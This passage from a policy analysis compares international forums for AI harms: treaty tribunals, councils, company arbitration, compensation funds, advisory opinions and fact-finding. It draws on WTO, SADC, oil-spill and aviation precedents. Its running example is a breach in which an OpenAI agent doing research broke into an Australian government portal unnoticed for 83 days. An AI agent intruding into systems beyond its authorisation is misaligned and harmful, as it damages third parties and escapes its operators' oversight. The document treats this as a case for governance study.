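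The UN committees suffer more from a lack of money than from attacks by states. The United States, the largest contributor to the UN's budget, has fallen far behind on its dues, and the cash shortage has led committees to cancel sessions. No ruling caused the shortage and it affects the whole UN, so it is not backlash in the strict sense, but it delays complainants just as much. A government that did want to punish a committee could cut its budget without criticising any of its decisions.

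### Do independent tribunals last?

In a 2005 article, *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, the American law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo argued that a tribunal works best when its judges depend on the governments in the dispute, for example because those governments chose them and may choose them again. Such judges have reason to stay close to what the parties agreed. Independent judges, in their view, may pursue their own ideals or the interests of other states, and governments will then ignore the tribunal or stop using it. Posner and Yoo treated Europe's successful courts as exceptions, explained by the continent's unusual political integration.

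Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year in *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They questioned how Posner and Yoo measured independence and success, and offered their own theory of constrained independence. A government gains from an independent tribunal because other states are more likely to believe its promises if it cannot pick the judge for a particular dispute. It can still restrain the tribunal by choosing judges carefully, narrowing the tribunal's powers, clarifying the treaty or criticising rulings in public.

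The collapse of the Appellate Body seems to support Posner and Yoo, but two other facts count against them. States have also turned against investment tribunals, which are close to Posner and Yoo's ideal because each side usually picks an arbitrator. And when 61 WTO members were free to design their own appeals, they chose a standing pool of arbitrators and binding awards.

Helfer and Slaughter seem closer to the truth, provided that governments can actually use the constraints. At the WTO, the moderate controls needed the agreement of many members. A single government could veto appointments on its own, but this was the most destructive control. If the United States had won a vote on zeroing, or lost one after a proper debate, it would have had a weaker excuse for closing the whole bench.

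Karen Alter, James Gathii and Helfer studied when backlash succeeds in a 2016 article on three African courts. (Gathii is the nominee whom the United States had opposed two years earlier.) In each case a government that had lost a politically sensitive case tried to punish the court:

- **West Africa:** The Gambia lost cases over its treatment of journalists and proposed limits on the regional court's human rights powers. The other governments rejected the proposal.
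- **East Africa:** Kenya objected to a 2006 ruling about how it chose members of the regional parliament. The governments added an appeals chamber, tight deadlines and new grounds for removing judges, but the court survived and continued to hear sensitive cases.
- **Southern Africa:** Zimbabwe succeeded in having the SADC Tribunal suspended.

Alter, Gathii and Helfer emphasise who defended the court and how the decision was made, since the governments' hostility alone does not explain the difference. In West Africa, the regional organisation's officials and civil society groups mobilised, and the proposal had to pass through legal experts and ministers before it reached the presidents. In southern Africa, the leaders bypassed most of these steps, and the tribunal's supporters organised too late. A slow procedure gives a court's allies time to act. At the WTO, the Appellate Body had many allies,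 including the 132 members behind Colombia's proposal, but the consensus rule made their number irrelevant.

### Warning signs for an AI forum

Four conditions recur in these disputes: a powerful state loses a case, the treaty text is vague enough for that state to say the judges invented the rule, governments have no practical way to correct a ruling, and an objecting state can block the appointment of judges.

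| | Powerful loser | Vague text | Hard to correct rulings | Appointments open to a block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO Appellate Body | The United States | Yes | Yes | Yes, by any member | No appeals since 2019 |
| SADC Tribunal | Zimbabwe, with its neighbours' support | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the region's leaders | Closed to individuals |
| Investment arbitration | Several, including Germany and Spain | Yes | Mostly | No | Some states left; the system survives |
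| European Court of Human Rights | Several, including Britain | Yes | Partly | No | Criticism and small reforms |

Five or six disputes are too few to prove a general rule. Vague text and unhappy losing parties seem to be normal, but the two tribunals that stopped working were the ones where governments could leave seats empty.

An AI forum would start with a warning sign of backlash, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and those two governments would be the respondents in many of the important cases. The United States was the respondent in more than a quarter of all WTO disputes and considered that unfair. Its share of AI disputes would probably be much higher.

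An AI treaty would probably be vague too. Suppose one required governments to take reasonable care over AI developers, and a tribunal ruled after the Medicare breach that the United States should have made OpenAI test its agents offline. American officials could repeat their WTO argument almost word for word, because the treaty would not mention offline testing and Congress would never have approved such a requirement. Listing the required precautions would remove that complaint, but a list written in 2024 would probably have missed the problem, since few governments were thinking about agents that break into websites during research. Judges would have to apply general words to new technology or leave victims without a remedy whenever the technology changed.

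A better answer is to make rulings easy to correct. In 2001, when arbitrators were reading "fair and equitable treatment" more broadly than the three NAFTA governments wanted, the governments issued a joint interpretation that bound future tribunals, and the system carried on. This was simple with three members, but a larger AI treaty would need to let a qualified majority, perhaps two-thirds, adopt interpretations and update the list of precautions every year or two. A government that disliked the offline-testing ruling could then ask for a vote, which it might lose, instead of attacking the forum.

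Appointments need the most care. The International Court of Justice avoids the WTO's problem because the UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its judges by majority, with no veto, and a judge whose term has ended stays until a successor takes over. In 2017 Britain failed to win re-election for its judge and was without one for the first time in the court's history. Britain complained little and stayed. A third safeguard would be to make the first ruling final if no appeal bench is available, so that the loser would gain nothing by disabling the bench.

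These safeguards also make a forum less attractive to the countries it most needs. The United States gave up its power to block rulings when it joined the WTO, but kept a veto over who would hear appeals. American negotiators have since seen how useful that veto is, and would probably want one in an AI treaty. Other governments could offer them more influence over the rules and a say in choosing the judges for their own cases, but should not offer a veto that could leave the tribunal with no judges.

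## Which kinds of forum have been proposed for AI, and how well does past experience support each?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to let an international body judge its AI industry, so a new forum would have to get their consent or work without it.

### What the United States and China say

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) links this rejection to pursuing "real AI sovereignty". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he invited other countries to partner with the United States in building AI.

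On 29 September, six days after Australia announced the Medicare breach, President Trump said he did not want to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on governing AI because he thought it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The two governments had just held talks on the subject. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026) describes these as their first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024.

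Also on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that asks the companies for four levels of checks on their work, including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that nobody could sue a company for breaking it. The companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Basu mentions no role for foreign governments or victims, but the auditors' records could later serve as evidence for them.

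China prefers a new organisation, and in July 2025 it proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Five more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). WAICO operates outside the UN system, and its founders include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia (Caixin Global, 2026).

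The ministry's summary of the agreement covers cooperation and governance but no procedure for disputes. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues for a stronger WAICO with binding safety standards, incident reporting and dispute resolution. Even if the members agreed to that, the United States would be very unlikely to accept judges from an organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

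### A tribunal inside an AI treaty

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes the most ambitious design. It consists of a broad treaty with more detailed agreements, called protocols, attached to it. The safety protocol would create five institutions, including an "Adjudicator" for disputes between member states. The Adjudicator could also take cases from places where national law lacks adequate liability rules. It would send its findings to a political council and recommend remedies or penalties.

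Cass-Beggs and colleagues give only an outline and do not specify who would appoint the judges or whether a victim could bring a case directly. The proposal's advantage is that the Adjudicator could draw on records and technical staff that an ordinary tribunal lacks, because a separate agency would set licensing standards for developers and monitor whether governments enforced them.

The closest precedent, apart from the WTO, is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose members accept compulsory procedures for many disputes. In September 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship, after a protest at an Arctic oil platform. The Netherlands went to the convention's tribunal in Hamburg, which ordered the release of the ship and crew in return for a bond about a month later. Russia refused to take part in the case, but it released the crew under an amnesty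 and later returned the ship. In 2019 it paid €2.7 million, about half of what arbitrators had awarded.

In 2016, arbitrators ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, but China rejected the award and kept its installations there. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which the case was brought. A treaty tribunal can act quickly and rule without the respondent's cooperation, but compliance is uncertain, and a powerful state may choose not to join the treaty.

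An AI treaty might also say too little for a tribunal to apply. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. These treaties start with general duties and leave the details to later protocols, which governments may never agree on. Villalobos and Maas recommend combining a wide scope with specific obligations on issues where governments already agree. A duty to report a breach to the affected country within 72 hours, for example, would give judges something definite to enforce.

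The CIGI proposal would do little about the Medicare breach. Its safety protocol concerns catastrophic risks, and a break-in at a statistics portal probably belongs in its lowest tier, where no common restrictions apply. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would still allow harmonised liability rules in that tier, but the proposal could help Australia only if those rules were adopted, the United States were a member and the council were willing to act on the Adjudicator's recommendation.

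### A council that demands an answer within days

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much faster procedure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the training of powerful models.

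Under Article XI, any member can raise a concern about another. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, an executive council considers the matter. It can require extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which may include military strikes. Scher and colleagues hope the council will act quickly enough to prevent governments from using force on their own, but the article sets no deadline for the council's decision and offers no compensation.

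The model is the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives governments up to ten days to answer such questions and encourages them to take suitable disputes to the ICJ. The AI draft's article on disputes has no equivalent reference to the court.

A more serious difference from the chemical weapons treaty is that Scher and colleagues would require consensus on the council for a surprise inspection. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. Even with that rule, no state has ever requested one.

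Majority voting helped the chemical weapons body deal with Syria. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The convention's members responded in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let their own staff identify those responsible for attacks. After the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, the members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Bashar al-Assad's government never accepted the findings, but Russia could not block them. Majority voting would not work this way on a two-member council, because the other member could not outvote the accused.

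Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to stop dangerous training, so it would treat the Medicare breach only as a possible sign of banned training. The draft bans new training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that many existing models exceed. Australia could file a complaint asking whether the model behind the agent had broken the ban, and the United States would have to reply within five days of the complaint. But Australia did not know about the breach for 83 days, so it could not have complained before then.

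### Arbitration with the company itself

A forum can avoid the problem of state consent if companies agree to answer claims directly. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Global clothing brands then signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which let the unions take a brand to arbitration.

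The unions brought two cases in 2016, alleging that brands had failed to make their suppliers repair dangerous factories quickly enough or to help pay for the repairs. Both settled. In the second settlement, in January 2018, a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair more than 150 factories. No government had to consent, and the unions could have enforced an award in most countries under the New York Convention. However, the public never learned the brands' names, and a government agency with a complaint about an AI system would probably want more openness.

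In 2019 a group led by Bruno Simma, a former ICJ judge, published the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, which adapt commercial arbitration for human rights disputes involving businesses. The rules provide for more transparency and allow a tribunal to protect witnesses. They also treat every dispute as commercial for the purposes of the New York Convention, which would remove the doubt about whether an AI agent's intrusion into a government website qualifies. But companies have shown little interest in the rules, and brands signed the Bangladesh accord only after a disaster threatened their reputations.

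A forum can secure companies' participation without relying on goodwill if participation is a condition of market access. Anyone who registers a .com internet address must accept a standard procedure for trademark complaints. A trademark owner can file a case with the World Intellectual Property Organization for $1,500 and usually gets a decision in about two months. If the owner wins, the company that handles the address's registration transfers or cancels it, unless the loser goes to court. The procedure has handled tens of thousands of disputes, mainly because the organisation that oversees internet addresses can require everyone who registers one to accept it. However, it awards no damages, and ownership of an address is much simpler to decide than the cause of an AI accident.

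Governments could create a similar condition by licensing only AI developers that accept arbitration. A small country that did this alone might lose access to the best models, so several would do better to act together, as the WTO members that set up the MPIA did. Governments would also have to apply the condition to their own companies or risk a trade complaint.

If OpenAI had accepted such a condition before June 2026, and the condition had covered systems that OpenAI ran abroad for its own research, Services Australia could have claimed directly against the company that held the logs. The condition could also have made developers pay the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing unauthorised access, which would have avoided the uncertainties of negligence law. But it would not help against a developer with no interest in the Australian market, or an anonymous attacker using a model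 that anyone can download.

### Funds and claims commissions

Some treaties provide compensation to victims without a finding of fault. When a tanker spills oil, the owner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. If that is not enough, an international fund pays more, using levies on companies in its member states that receive large quantities of oil by sea. The fund covers clean-up costs and the lost income of people such as fishermen and hotel owners.

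The international compensation scheme for tanker oil spills has dealt with more than 150 spills since 1978, but it caps the compensation for each one. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the Spanish courts put the losses at more than €1.5 billion, while the scheme offered about €172 million. The United States never joined, partly because Congress wanted higher compensation than the treaties allowed, and created its own fund in 1990.

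Nuclear treaties make the operator of a plant liable without fault, usually up to a limit, and require it to have insurance or other financial cover. The Soviet Union had joined none of them when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the other countries affected. The United States ratified one of these treaties in 2008, partly because it protects American reactor suppliers by directing claims to the plant's operator. AI companies might likewise accept a levy if it also limited their liability, although victims of a very large accident could then go uncompensated.

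*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines nuclear, environmental, financial and vaccine schemes as models for cross-border AI harm. Tran sorts risks by complexity and by how quickly someone has to respond. Private insurance works best where the victims are few and the loss is easy to measure, and insurers are already testing policies for chatbot errors. In nuclear-scale accidents, a government usually has to cover losses above a certain amount. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for AI, and does not propose a particular institution because rivalry between states makes agreement unlikely.

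The Medicare breach would be a simple claim for a fund to handle. There was one victim, Services Australia could show its invoices, and nobody would have to prove what OpenAI knew. The cost to the industry could also be small. To use invented numbers, if agents caused 100 breaches a year at $2 million each, and the member companies earned $200 billion, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would cover them. The main drawback is that careful and careless developers would pay the same rate. To correct this, the fund would need to charge higher rates to companies with bad records, or recover money from those at fault.

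A breach of patients' records would produce far more claims. The best precedent for handling so many claims is the UN Compensation Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 to pay for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion. People who had fled could receive a fixed sum, typically $2,500, by proving that they had left Iraq or Kuwait, without evidence of their losses. An AI commission could similarly pay a standard amount to everyone whose records an agent had copied.

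However, Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council declared it liable and took part of its oil revenue. The United States could veto any such plan against it. The Space Liability Convention has a gentler version, in which either government can require a claims commission if a year of negotiation fails. The commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound, and no state has used the procedure.

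Governments sometimes settle accidents without any forum. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States blamed bad maps and paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. Governments can also agree to waive claims against one another. Völkerrechtsblog points out that the partners in the International Space Station have done this, and countries that develop AI together might prefer the same arrangement.

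### An advisory opinion

Australia could seek an advisory opinion from the ICJ through the UN General Assembly without American consent. Later claimants could rely on the opinion in any other forum, though it would not establish what OpenAI did.

Whether the International Court of Justice gives an advisory opinion can depend on which body asks for it. In 1996 the court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons, because the question lay outside the organisation's work. It did answer the General Assembly, but the judges split seven to seven on the central issue, and the court could not say whether a state might lawfully use the weapons when its survival was at stake. A similarly vague opinion on AI would leave claimants worse off, because governments could cite the court's doubts in their defence.

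Governments also react differently to these opinions. Britain rejected the court's 2019 opinion that it should give up the Chagos Islands, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand them to Mauritius. Israel kept its barrier in the West Bank after the court advised in 2004 that the route was illegal. An opinion seems to work best when it adds to existing diplomatic pressure. Australia could probably find allies, since many countries use American AI models and have few ways to complain about them.

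### Fact-finding without a ruling

After a plane crash, an international investigation normally begins without any dispute over jurisdiction, because the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization put the country where the plane crashed in charge. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. The investigation aims to prevent further accidents, and the rules keep it separate from any process for deciding who is to blame.

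Joint air accident investigations give a country access to foreign technology that it could not otherwise inspect. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, Indonesian investigators worked with American officials and Boeing. Their 2019 report criticised a flight control system that relied on a single sensor. By then another 737 MAX had crashed in Ethiopia, and regulators around the world had grounded the plane. The United States accepts these investigations even though they can damage its largest aircraft maker, partly because airlines and passengers need to trust American planes.

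Under a similar system for AI, Australia would have led an inquiry into the Medicare breach, and the United States would have helped it get records from OpenAI. Investigators could have checked OpenAI's account of what the agent read and why the company missed the breach in June. METR and Redwood Research did something comparable after the Hugging Face attack, but only at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI set the period they could examine.

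Fact-finding would not pay Services Australia's costs. It might not help with a lawsuit either, because companies speak more freely if their evidence cannot be used against them. American law, for instance, keeps the US safety board's own accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. An AI treaty could let courts use the logs while keeping staff interviews confidential.

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, but it assesses the technology in general and does not investigate incidents. The panel published its first report in time for a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings (2026). Giving the panel a small team of investigators would need less political agreement than creating a court, though the investigators would still depend on governments to obtain companies' records.

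### The Medicare breach in each forum

| Forum | Who would have to agree | What Australia might get | Support from past experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty tribunal | The United States, by joining the treaty | A recommended remedy, if the treaty covered small breaches | Good for members, but powerful states stay out or resist |
| Treaty council | The United States and China | An explanation within five days of complaining | Weak when the accused sits on the council |
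| Arbitration with the company | OpenAI | Its costs, if the terms covered them | Good in a few narrow fields |
| Compensation fund | States whose developers would pay the levy | Its costs, without proving fault | Good for oil spills, up to a ceiling |
| Advisory opinion | A majority in the UN General Assembly | Clearer law for later cases | Mixed |
| Fact-finding | The United States, or OpenAI alone | An independent account of what happened | Good in aviation |

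### Would national courts and regulators do better?

International forums for AI harms may be unnecessary, since national courts can order companies to hand over documents and can seize their property, while regulators can act within days. No international tribunal has changed an AI company's behaviour as quickly as Italy's privacy regulator did in 2023. In March that year it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The company restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

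Regulators can also cooperate without creating a court. More than 120 securities regulators have signed an agreement under which they obtain bank and trading records for one another. AI regulators could do the same with activity logs, which would solve much of the evidence problem. National laws are also easier to change than treaties, so a country can correct its mistakes without persuading dozens of others.

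These arguments are strong for Australia. It has a working court system, a new regulator on the way and a market that OpenAI wants to keep. If California's regulators could obtain logs for Australia's, and California's courts would enforce an Australian award, Australia would have little need for an international forum in a case of this size.

The objection is weaker when the home government protects the developer, as it might protect a military contractor. Italy's order also worked because OpenAI did not want to lose Italian users. A country like Antigua has far fewer users, so blocking a service there would put less pressure on the developer, and its courts cannot enforce a judgment against a company with no property there. It would have to rely on a foreign regulator being willing to investigate on its behalf, and on lawyers it might not be able to afford.
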